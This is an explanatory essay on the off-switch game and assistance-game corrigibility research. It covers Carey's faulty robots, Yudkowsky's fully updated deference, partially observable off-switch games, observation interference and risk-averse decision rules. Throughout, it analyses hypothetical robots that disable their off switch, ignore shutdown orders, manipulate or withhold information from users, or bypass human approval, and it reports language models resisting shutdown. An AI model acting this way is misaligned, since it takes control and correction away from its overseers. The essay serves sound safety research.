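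This works only if the robot can't avoid the switch. When Carey gives the faulty robot a way around it, the robot takes it, because it knows that people occasionally order a shutdown by mistake. Programmers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then the correct robots would shut down too and nobody would gain anything. They could also make the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the robot expects from carrying on, which is called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, this succeeds if avoiding the switch would slightly lower the robot's expected reward and fails if it would slightly raise it, for instance because the robot can reuse the switch's parts.

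A defender of assistance games could reply that the faulty robot should have doubted its own code. This is a good reply to the sign error. Suppose the robot gave a 1 percent probability that its sign was wrong, and assumed that the human picks at random one time in a hundred. When the human recommends the safe action, the probability that the risky one is worth −50 rises from 0.005 to 0.5. The risky action's expected value falls to about −11, and the robot takes her advice.

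But the robot has to be uncertain about the part of its model that is wrong, and Carey gives an example where it isn't. In the check that Milli and colleagues proposed, a robot obeys for an initial period and tests whether its model explains the orders. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and represents both as a single action. The human keeps ordering the good one, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad one forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down. A prior over rewards doesn't help here, because the error lies in how the robot classifies actions.

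Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute, so designers will use approximations and make mistakes in them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cites Carey's work to warn that badly specified uncertainty about rewards can leave a system incorrigible.

Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, simple module, with code that engineers could verify rigorously. The module would watch for shutdown commands and override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks a system like this could probably be described within CIRL but doesn't construct one. The override looks fairly easy to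 build, but it's much harder to make sure that a robot with the wrong goals never gains by getting around it.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a more general objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the human knows something that it doesn't. But it could learn this by observing people and then act on its own. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, the human's command to stop gives it no new information, so it has no reason to obey.

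A robot that foresees this may resist being switched off while it is still uncertain. In the flight example, suppose the robot can disable the switch, check its owner's calendar to see whether she is meeting anyone, and then decide. This yields 3, the same as asking an owner who never errs. If she errs one time in twenty, asking yields only 2.75, so the robot does better to disable the switch first. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that other sources could give the robot an incentive to disable the switch, learn from them, and then choose.

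The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the objection with a dialogue in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and its best guess is blue. The humans try to shut it down, arguing that it should let them because they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. The AI asks what the colour is. They answer red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

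In assistance-game terms, this AI's prior includes every colour of paperclip but no future without paperclips. The AI starts out uncertain and correctly learns from people which colour they prefer, but this doesn't protect them, because its prior excludes their actual preferences.

Designers might try to stop the robot from updating fully by making it believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about preferences, but the robot would then learn nothing from a press of the off switch and would have no reason to defer. If it remains uncertain and sees no way to learn more, it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, as the coffee robot did.

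The robot can also use all the available evidence and remain far from certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* analyses a robot that assumes the human acts as if she were alone. If two goals make the same actions optimal for her, seeing her take one of those actions doesn't change the robot's belief about which goal she has. If one goal's optimal actions are a subset of the other's, the observation helps a little but leaves the robot uncertain, however rarely she errs.

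### The replies

The AI researcher Daniel Filan raised a version of this objection in an interview with Hadfield-Menell, suggesting that a robot must at some point have learned everything that human behaviour can teach it. Hadfield-Menell replied that this isn't necessarily true if preferences drift. In the earlier flight example, drift kept the robot unsure enough to go on asking. But drift keeps the robot uncertain only about possibilities that its prior contains. For example, an AI that believed favourite colours change would keep asking about colours but would still make paperclips.

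He also said that nobody would need an off switch if the designers had set up the inference correctly and it had truly removed the uncertainty. This is right if the robot also knows the facts, because it would then overrule only her mistakes. But a robot that has settled on the wrong answer can be just as confident as one that has found the right one, and people would want the switch because they can't be sure which they have.

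Russell comes closest to a reply in a footnote to the off-switch paper. He and his co-authors argue there that even a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may still need an off switch, because she may know a fact about the world that it lacks and see that its plan would be disastrous. Her command can then give the robot new information even after it has learned all her preferences. This answers Yudkowsky as long as she knows something relevant that the robot doesn't and the robot takes that into account. The answer is weaker if the robot expects to find out the facts for itself.

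Hadfield-Menell's most far-reaching suggestion was that building systems that end up as fully rational optimizers is probably a mistake. He expects managing goals to become as important a part of AI as achieving them. That may well be right, but the off-switch theorem is about a robot that maximizes expected payoff, so his suggestion calls for a different theory.

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what designers can get right. Alexander distinguishes an AI so good that nobody would want to stop it, which he calls a sovereign, from a corrigible one that lets people stop it and try again. An assistance game with a correct prior and a correct model of the human would eventually produce something like a sovereign. Defenders can add that a robot with a lot at stake would gather evidence for a long time before doing anything irreversible, and that people give plenty of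 evidence that they don't want to die. But the robot interprets this evidence through its model of human behaviour, so the defence assumes that the model is at least roughly right. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against anyone who offers the off switch as a safeguard in case the model is wrong.

### Control without the right motive

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control by what the robot does, whatever its reasons. In their model the robot first acts, possibly in ways that influence the human. She then either requests a shutdown or doesn't, and the robot responds. A shutdown counts only if any other systems that the robot has created also stop. They look for three properties:

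- Obedience: if the human requests a shutdown, the robot shuts down, including in situations where she wouldn't normally have made the request.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect carrying on to be worse.
- Caution: people can always shut the robot down without expecting to end up worse off than some neutral level, which the model sets at 0.

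Caution prevents an obedient robot from making itself indispensable to a vigilant owner. Without caution, the flight robot could cancel its owner's original ticket before asking her about the new one. If she then switched the robot off, she would have no flight at all, which might be worth −20 to her, so she would approve a change worth −8.

Carey and Everitt compare a robot that has all three properties with robots that meet two other definitions.

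| Definition | What the robot must do | What the human can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | Obey, keep her vigilant and be cautious | At least 0 on average |
| Shutdown alignment | Shut down whenever a vigilant human would request it, whatever she actually says | At least 0 on average, if the robot is also cautious |
| Non-obstruction | Leave her at least as well off as a shutdown would, even if her values and requests changed | No worse than a shutdown, which may itself be costly |

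Shutdown alignment needs less supervision but gives people less control. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user so that her requests become misleading, works out what she really wants, and does the opposite of what she says, so she gets the outcome she prefers. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give her a utility of −1, while shutting it down would give her 0. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the changes in her values and behaviour don't make her less vigilant.

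They also prove that a CIRL robot is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

1. It can tell her preferences with certainty from what it has observed.
2. It controls whether it shuts down.
3. She never requests a shutdown when carrying on would be better.
4. It knows everything that she has observed, apart from her preferences themselves.

The robot's certainty is the danger in Yudkowsky's objection, but here its certainty about the human's true preferences is a condition for success. The other conditions are also demanding, and a single needless press of the switch violates the third.

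Another of their examples shows how a CIRL robot can go wrong when it misjudges people. The human wants one of three options, and the robot can manipulate her before she reports which. In one version of the game, manipulation shifts her report to the next option, and in another it has no effect on her report. The CIRL robot decides which version is more likely, manipulates her, and corrects her report for the effect it expects. It earns slightly more than 2/3 if it guesses correctly, but −2/3 if it guesses wrongly, which is worse than shutting down. A robot that leaves her alone and does what she says earns 2/3 in both versions. It gives up a small gain but doesn't need to know how manipulation affects her.

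Carey and Everitt propose to make obedience, vigilance and caution constraints, and to let the robot pursue any reward within them. This stops the robot from trading safety for reward, as would putting safety first in a strict ranking of goals, though the two methods differ. If at least one policy satisfies the constraints, the method finds one that is shutdown instructable. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility, and Carey and Everitt point out that if designers could write that down, they could give it to the robot directly. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on the human's utility, but shutdown still needs a careful definition for a system that runs a power grid or has passed its work on to other machines.

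### Can a trained system have this objective?

In an assistance game, the designers write down the robot's payoff and its prior. Developers of modern AI systems mostly train a neural network until it behaves well on the training examples, rather than writing the program that makes the decisions. Many different programs can behave equally well on those examples. Some might keep track of their uncertainty about what people want and learn from being corrected. Others might imitate this behaviour wherever training rewarded it and act differently elsewhere. Even a training reward identical to the human's payoff wouldn't guarantee that the trained system pursues that payoff.

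Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis, and that building today's systems as solutions to them wouldn't meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Such systems would need to track uncertainty about human goals far better than current inference methods can. He does expect nearer-term benefits, such as recommender systems that aim for more than clicks.

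Current language models are not built as players of assistance games. They have no explicit prior over a person's preferences, and nothing in their training ensures that they treat a shutdown command as evidence about those preferences. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly instructed not to. Because these models don't meet the assumptions of the off-switch theorem, this finding doesn't contradict the theorem, but the theorem also can't guarantee that they will allow themselves to be shut down.

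## Must the human know everything the robot knows?

The off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows what the proposed action would do, but she often won't if the robot has seen information she hasn't. In the flight example, the robot may have seen data suggesting that the airline will cancel the earlier flight. The human still knows her own preferences perfectly, but her answer is a less reliable guide to whether the change would benefit her.

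Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see only part of the situation. Russell is one of the co-authors. Their game has one round:

1. Chance draws a state of the world $S$ from a prior that both players know. The state can include the human's preferences as well as other facts.
2. The human receives an observation $O^H$ and the robot receives an observation $O^A$. Neither sees the other's.
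3. The robot and the human make their moves as in the original game.
4. Both players receive $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it doesn't.

The human is still rational, the players still share the same payoff, and there is still no penalty for asking, so any failure to defer must come from what the players know.

### The File Deletion Game

In the paper's main example, a human wants the robot to help her delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot has legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, again with equal probability, and only the robot knows which. Running the code yields the following payoffs, and not running it yields 0.

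| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0, whereas legacy code on version 2.0 just fails to delete the files.

Suppose the robot always asks. The human can't tell which code it has, so she decides by the average payoff. On version 1.0, approving would yield (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would yield (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The code then runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

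Her answers are right for modern code but wrong for legacy code, which she refuses on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves on version 2.0, where it fails. The robot can therefore do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. This yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other policy pair does as well. So a robot that shares the payoff of a perfectly rational human sometimes doesn't defer to her.

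The robot reaches the same answer if it calculates the incentive to defer, $\Delta$, separately for each type of code. With legacy code, waiting yields −0.5 on average and acting yields 1, so $\Delta$ is −1.5. With modern code, waiting yields 2.5 and the alternatives yield 0, so $\Delta$ is 2.5. To the robot, a rational human who lacks a relevant fact looks much like a human who makes mistakes. But thinking harder wouldn't help her, because she is already making the best use of what she knows.

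### When one player knows all that the other knows

The original theorem rules this problem out because, as Garber and colleagues point out, only the robot lacks information in that game. They find a weaker condition that is enough to restore deference. The robot's observations must be redundant, which means that they add nothing to what the human's observations already reveal about the state:

$$\Pr(S \mid O^H, O^A) = \Pr(S \mid O^H).$$

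If this holds, there is an optimal policy pair in which the robot always waits. The human needn't know the whole state, or even what the robot has seen. For example, a robot may have guessed at its owner's plans from a few of her emails. If she knows her plans and the robot has no other relevant information, it can leave the decision to her. She may be unsure whether her flight will leave on time, but the robot can't help her with that.

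The mirror result is that if the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the robot never waits. This robot has learned her preferences and every relevant fact she knows, much like the robot in Yudkowsky's objection. It could still ask her permission before acting, and would lose nothing as long as she always said yes, but then her permission would be a formality.

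### More information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues show that, between these extremes, a robot doesn't always defer more when the human learns more or when the robot knows less, although it seems natural to expect that it would.

The example about the human's information is a variant of the File Deletion Game with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

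| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses to let the robot run version 1 code, which does harm on average, and approves version 2 code. The robot's best policy is to ask about both types of code, which yields a payoff of 1.

If she sees the full version number, she also approves on version 1.1. Approving is right for type B code but wrong for type A, and she can't tell the two apart. Asking her about type A code now yields 1/3 on average, while running it without asking yields 2/3. The robot therefore asks only about type B, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. If it still asked about both types, her extra information would raise the payoff only to 7/6.

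In the example about the robot's information, an assistant can fix bugs for a programmer, who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. For a novice, the assistant's help is worth 2, 3 or 4 respectively. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2, because the assistant sometimes introduces new bugs. The programmer knows her own skill but not the number of bugs. An assistant that can count the bugs fixes them without asking if there are many, and otherwise asks her first. Every decision is then correct, because novices approve and experts refuse when asked.

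Now suppose the assistant can't distinguish "some" bugs from "many". It has to treat the two cases alike, although it should ask in only one of them. Acting yields 2 on average and asking yields 1.75, so it acts in both cases. It now asks only if there are few bugs, so it defers less than before despite knowing less.

Garber and colleagues explain these results by which combinations of cases the two players can let through. New information makes new combinations possible, and the best of them may require the robot to defer more or less often. They also prove that giving either player more information never lowers the expected payoff of the optimal policy pair, even when it makes the robot defer less.

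### Letting the players talk

The robot could solve the File Deletion Game by telling the human which code it has. If it can report everything it has seen, the human knows all that it knows, so it can always defer to her. She then approves legacy code only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0, which raises the expected payoff to 2.

However, the players would also get 2 if she reported her version number and the robot made every decision alone. Because they share a payoff, the robot has no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other, so designers who want it to defer have to make sure that the robot reports and the human decides.

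A channel that carries only some of the robot's information can make the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed an example to show this. The robot makes either a common observation or one of two rare ones, each of which has a small probability $p$. The human sees one of four equally likely signals. The table gives the payoff from acting, multiplied by the probability of the robot's observation. The expected payoff is the sum of the entries for which the action goes ahead, divided by four.

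| Human's signal | Rare observation 1 | Rare observation 2 | Common observation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the robot can't send messages, it always waits for the human's decision. She approves only on signal 4, and the expected payoff is 7.5. If the robot can send one of two messages, it does best to tell her which rare observation it has made and to act without waiting after the common one, for an expected payoff of about 9.88. With $p = 0.01$, the robot goes from always waiting to waiting 2 percent of the time. A third message would let it report the common observation as well. It would then go back to always waiting, and the expected payoff would be about 10.38.

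This table has 1.5 where the paper's table has 1. With 1, the robot could do equally well with two messages by always asking and using one message for both the common observation and a rare one. Using 1.5 breaks the tie, so the paper's conclusion stands.

Limiting what the human can tell the robot isn't a reliable way to increase deference either. In another of the paper's examples, the robot asks 40 percent of the time if she can send it one of two messages, but only 20 percent of the time if she can't send any.

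The human also has to understand what the robot's question means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the human operator can't see. Going ahead is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and she puts the probability of damage at 0.3. She therefore expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from going ahead, and wouldn't intervene even if the robot asked. Since asking lowers the payoff in this model and would achieve nothing, the robot goes ahead and the stack will probably fall.

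If both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator can infer from the question that the shelf is damaged, and she stops the robot. Tong finds that the players can also reach this result over repeated rounds. The operator may learn from the outcomes, though in this example one of those outcomes could be a toppled stack. Or the robot may ask in one round in order to change how she responds in the next. The failure arises partly because this robot can only ask or go ahead, whereas a robot in the off-switch game could also switch itself off.

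Tong's model combines CIRL with *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies when people should use their limited capacity for oversight but leaves out uncertainty about preferences.

### When the robot hides information

A robot may also influence what the human sees, and it could sometimes do better by keeping her less informed. Garber and colleagues consider a human who judges each request only by her own observations and infers nothing from the robot's asking. In one example, her expected payoff rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when she can no longer tell two of three situations apart. She then approves the action in both, and the robot, which has information she lacks, switches itself off when it expects the action to do harm.

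*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) studies this incentive in assistance games with any number of rounds. An action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it.

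An optimal assistant often has good reason to reveal information. Suppose it tries to install some software, succeeding half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log of the installation, the expected payoff from running the experiment is −0.5, so she doesn't run it and the payoff is 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, and the expected payoff is 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which can reward a system for hiding error messages. They prove that an assistant without private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes if she plays her part in an optimal policy pair.

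An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may need to hide other information to convey it. In one example, the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Only some of them are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which, but all it can do is remove versions from the list, so its best policy is to remove all the incompatible ones. If four versions are available and one is compatible, she would choose correctly a quarter of the time from the full list and every time from the shortened one.

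Whether she has lost information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows only that it has removed some entries, she learns less than she would from the full list. But if she knows that it always removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the shortened list which ones are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for the assistant's whole policy, and prove that some optimal policy pair always avoids this kind of interference. They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, which is why they call it interference rather than deception. Most users of real AI systems don't know the system's policy this well.

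An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only slightly which company made the processors. The assistant doesn't know these preferences and will later have to choose a computer for her. If both computers on offer use ordinary processors, the assistant can learn only the slight preference from her choice. It can learn the strong preference by making one computer look as if it is built around graphics chips. Many people would call this lying, even though it is for her benefit. She could make the interference unnecessary by using her choice as a code for her strong preference, but she is unlikely to do so unless she and the assistant have agreed on the code. If they can send each other messages freely, the assistant has no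 need to interfere.

Human error is another reason to interfere, even if neither player has private information. In the paper's example, a human chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. From a short summary she learns which is better, and from the full manual she also learns by how much. If she makes Boltzmann errors with $\beta = 1$, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. She does worse with the manual because half the time she learns that only 1 is at stake, and a Boltzmann human makes more errors when less is at stake. With the summary, she always chooses as if the average, 4, were at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that she is more likely to misread the longer document, but length plays no part in their calculation.

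They also simulated a human choosing one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes. The human sees one attribute, and the assistant sees the other for some of the products. The assistant can hide products from her, but then she can't use what she knows about them. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best to hide four products and in effect choose for her. When she was more rational, hiding products wasted more information that she could have used. Hiding products only did harm if the assistant had no private observations, and it helped more the more the assistant knew. The experiment used one simple game and one model of human error, so the sizes of these effects might differ with real people.

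### Is it a safety failure if the human benefits?

In the File Deletion Game, a robot that always asked would lower the human's payoff by 0.75 on average. If someone had asked her beforehand whether she wanted to decide about legacy code, she would have said no. On this view, the robot is doing what it should, and an off switch is valuable only because it usually leads to better outcomes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* similarly concludes that some interference benefits the human, and suggests that systems could disclose it and let users override it.

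The game also makes non-deference look worse than it may be, because "act" covers both skipping a question and disabling the off switch. Most people would be happy for a program to run harmless code without asking, but would object if it disabled its off switch first. The two have the same payoffs in a one-round game. Separating them doesn't remove the problem, though, because the human's decisions about legacy code are wrong in every case. If she tried to switch the robot off, it would have the same reason to ignore her.

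Garber and colleagues give a reason to count this as a failure. The common payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about, even if it is the best available description of what she acts to maximize, so a policy that is optimal by that payoff may be bad for her. This is harder for her to detect because she can't see which code the robot has. A robot that bypasses her because it is right looks the same to her as one that bypasses her because of a programming error.

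*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore separates corrigibility from the rest of the robot's payoff. It adds a small set of utilities to an adapted version of the partially observable off-switch game and proves that they are sufficient for corrigibility there. One part of the method penalizes any first move that permanently removes future options, which is meant to eliminate incentives to prevent or cause shutdown. In the File Deletion Game, large enough penalties for bypassing the human and for switching itself off would make the robot always ask, for a payoff of 1. If designers penalized only bypassing the human, the robot would switch itself off when it had legacy code and ask when it had modern code, for a payoff of 1.25.

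So the human would give up 0.5 or 0.75 per task for a robot that never bypasses her. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the robot is to be wrong and how much damage it could do. If a faulty robot that bypassed her would lower her payoff by 100 on average, and the penalties prevented this by making even faulty robots ask, one faulty robot in a hundred would be enough to justify always asking. When the only risk is a failed file deletion, she might reasonably prefer the robot that sometimes acts alone.

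*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on. The paper accepts that many agents would plausibly meet this condition, but treats it as a separate question whether shutting them down would therefore be catastrophically difficult. In the File Deletion Game, for example, the robot has a reason to bypass the human, but doing so isn't catastrophic because the worst result is a payoff of −1.

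If the robot could tell the human everything relevant, as it can with a single message in the File Deletion Game, she wouldn't have to choose between payoff and control. Emmons and colleagues doubt that communication will always be this easy, because messages take people time and effort, and the human and the robot may not understand each other.

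## Will the robot always find it worth asking?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their proof as exactly analogous to an older theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected payoff. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of the theorem in 1967. The philosopher Brian Skyrms writes in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s.

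Suppose an agent has to choose one of the acts $A_1, \dots, A_n$. It can choose now, or it can first learn which of several possible answers $E_k$ is true. If it chooses now, it has to pick one act for all the answers, so the best it can expect is

$$\max_j \sum_k \Pr(E_k)\,\mathrm{EU}(A_j \mid E_k).$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}(A_j \mid E_k)$ is the expected utility of act $A_j$ if the answer is $E_k$. If the agent learns the answer first, it can pick a different act for each one and expects

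$$\sum_k \Pr(E_k)\,\max_j \mathrm{EU}(A_j \mid E_k).$$

For each answer, the best act given that answer is at least as good as the act the agent would have picked before hearing it. The second sum is therefore at least as large as the first, and it is larger unless one act is best for every answer.

In the flight example, the acts are rebooking and switching off, and the answers are the owner's yes and no. Choosing now yields 1, and choosing after a truthful answer yields 3. The difference of 2 is both the value of the information and the incentive to defer, $\Delta$. But Good's theorem has its own conditions, and the robot is guaranteed to find it worth asking only if they also hold.

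### What a question costs

If a question takes time and attention that the owner values at $c$, the flight robot asks only if $c$ is below 2. For a more confident robot, $c$ must be much smaller. If $c$ is 0.1, the robot won't ask once the probability $p$ that she wants the change is above 0.9875. For any $c$ above zero, a robot that is confident enough won't ask.

Freedman and Gleave (2022) conclude in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that an optimal assistant will sometimes act on its own judgement, and that hardly anyone would want one that asked permission for every trivial movement. They find it unclear whether an assistant that sometimes acts without asking, but would still stop when told to, counts as corrigible.

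Even when asking isn't worthwhile, the robot has a reason to leave the switch working, as long as its owner interrupts only bad changes. With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.1$, asking yields 3.86 and rebooking with the switch disabled yields 3.88. If the robot instead starts rebooking with the switch working, and its owner has an even chance of noticing in time to stop a bad change, the result is 3.88 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 8 = 3.92, the best of the three.

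"Free" also means that asking doesn't change the thing the robot is asking about. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Similarly, a robot planning a surprise party spoils the surprise if it asks the owner whether she wants one. Suppose the party is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25, so that going ahead without asking has an expected value of 1. If knowing in advance reduces the +4 to +1, asking has an expected value of only 0.75, even though the owner would cancel a party she didn't want.

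The world also mustn't depend on whether the robot asks, or on a prediction of what it would do without asking. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would pick without any hints and puts a dollar in it. If you pick without hints, you can expect to get the dollar. A friend then offers you a note naming the right box, which you think is 90 percent likely to be correct. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents. A robot would be easier to predict than a person, because anyone with a copy of its software could run it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that Good's guarantee can also fail in games, where other players may react when someone becomes better informed.

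### More than one round

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a robot that shuts down loses only the action the human has just refused. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds. In each round of their example, the robot can take an action worth −1 or one worth +1, but it doesn't know these values. It proposes the −1 action first. The human can only approve it or order a shutdown, so she orders a shutdown.

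The robot learns from this that the action is bad, but learns nothing about the other one. It earns 0 if it obeys, but it can earn 99 over the remaining rounds if it ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the good action. So the robot disobeys, even though the human is perfectly rational and they share the same payoff.

Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. A rational human will say "wait" if the robot has something better to propose. If she tells it to shut down instead, it has nothing better to propose, so it loses nothing by obeying.

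The robot doesn't gain anything by shutting down either, because it could stay on and do nothing without losing anything. A small chance of human error is therefore enough to make it disobey. Suppose the other action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and that the human never approves a bad action but says "shut down" instead of "wait" one time in a hundred. After an order to shut down, the robot puts the probability that the other action is good at just under 0.01. With 99 rounds left, staying on to ask about it is worth about 0.98. If the next question lowered the human's payoff by 1, the robot would obey, so the loss that discourages a robot from asking can also make it more willing to shut down.

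People are probably more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single step. Freedman and Gleave therefore consider having the robot ask about each small step, but then the number of questions and the total burden of asking them grow with the length of the game. A commenter on their post added that small steps can be hard to judge too; for example, nobody can tell whether it is safe to send a particular bit over the internet.

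The disobedience in the 100-round example is fairly mild, since the robot never takes the action the human refused. Freedman and Gleave suggest that corrigibility may come in degrees, and that a robot that doesn't meet the strict definition could still avoid the worst outcomes. That is plausible for this robot, which believes her when she says an action is bad. It is less reassuring if the robot has the wrong prior or the wrong model of her errors.

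### Robots that would rather not know

A robot might also choose not to ask even when asking uses no time or effort. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that Good's theorem applies only to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and doubts that AI agents will meet either condition.

Some decision rules, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, give extra weight to bad outcomes. Buchak's rule starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, a 0.75 chance of an improvement counts as only 0.5625. Agents that follow this rule sometimes avoid free information, because they give extra weight to the risk that it will mislead them.

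Suppose the owner in the flight example gives the wrong answer 30 percent of the time. A robot that maximizes expected utility still asks her, because asking yields 1.5 and rebooking yields 1. For a robot that squares probabilities, rebooking is worth −8 + 0.5625 × 12 = −1.25, and switching off is worth 0. If it asks, it has a 0.925 chance of avoiding a bad change and a 0.525 chance of making a good one, so asking is worth

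$$-8 + 0.925^2 \times 8 + 0.525^2 \times 4 \approx -0.05.$$

The robot therefore switches itself off without asking. It would follow her answer if it heard it, but it prefers not to hear it.

This failure is fairly harmless, and caution can also make a robot more willing to ask. If a robot puts the probability of a good change at 0.95 and its owner errs one time in ten, it will ask her if it squares probabilities, but rebook without asking if it maximizes expected utility.

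The result is worse with imprecise probabilities, another case that Neth mentions. Suppose the robot puts the probability of a good change at exactly 0.75, but thinks its owner's error rate could be anything from 0 to 1. It judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over this range. If she says yes, the change could be certainly good (she is always right) or certainly bad (she is always wrong), so the robot would switch off. It would also switch off if she says no, for the same reason. It expects 0 if it listens to her and 1 if it rebooks without listening, so it rebooks. It would do the same if the range ran from 0 to any number above 0.4.

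Designers could avoid these decision rules, but Neth argues that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want machines that share this attitude.

The requirement about updating is harder to satisfy by choice. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he is better off without the experiment. Neth argues that advanced machines would face a milder version of this problem. Updating exactly by Bayes' rule is NP-hard in general, and a sufficiently advanced machine would realize that it can malfunction, as any physical machine can. If a robot gives any positive probability to breaking Bayes' rule, then in some situation it maximizes expected utility by refusing free information.

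These arguments barely apply to the original off-switch game. When the human is rational, waiting yields the better of $U_a$ and 0 whatever her preferences are, so it is always at least as good as acting or switching off. The robot doesn't need probabilities to work this out. Waiting is therefore allowed by any decision rule that never prefers an option that is worse in some cases and better in none, and both rules above meet that condition. If her choice takes effect automatically, the robot also doesn't have to update correctly, because it doesn't have to use her answer. Aversion to information becomes a problem when her answers may be wrong, as in both flight examples here, or when the robot has to interpret the answer and carry it out itself.

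### Answers that mislead

Neth's other argument works even if the robot meets all of Good's conditions. He adapts an example from Russell in which an assistant, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will want the hotel with probability 0.9, in which case it is worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

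Now suppose Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever way she leans. If she doesn't want the hotel, booking it is worth −5 on average, so deferring to her yields

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon.$$

This falls below 40 once $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2 percent. The calculation is the same as for human errors, even if Alice hasn't made one. Rob may have misheard her, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. A better microphone would fix only the mishearing. However small the chance of a misleading answer, Rob will stop deferring if he is confident enough.

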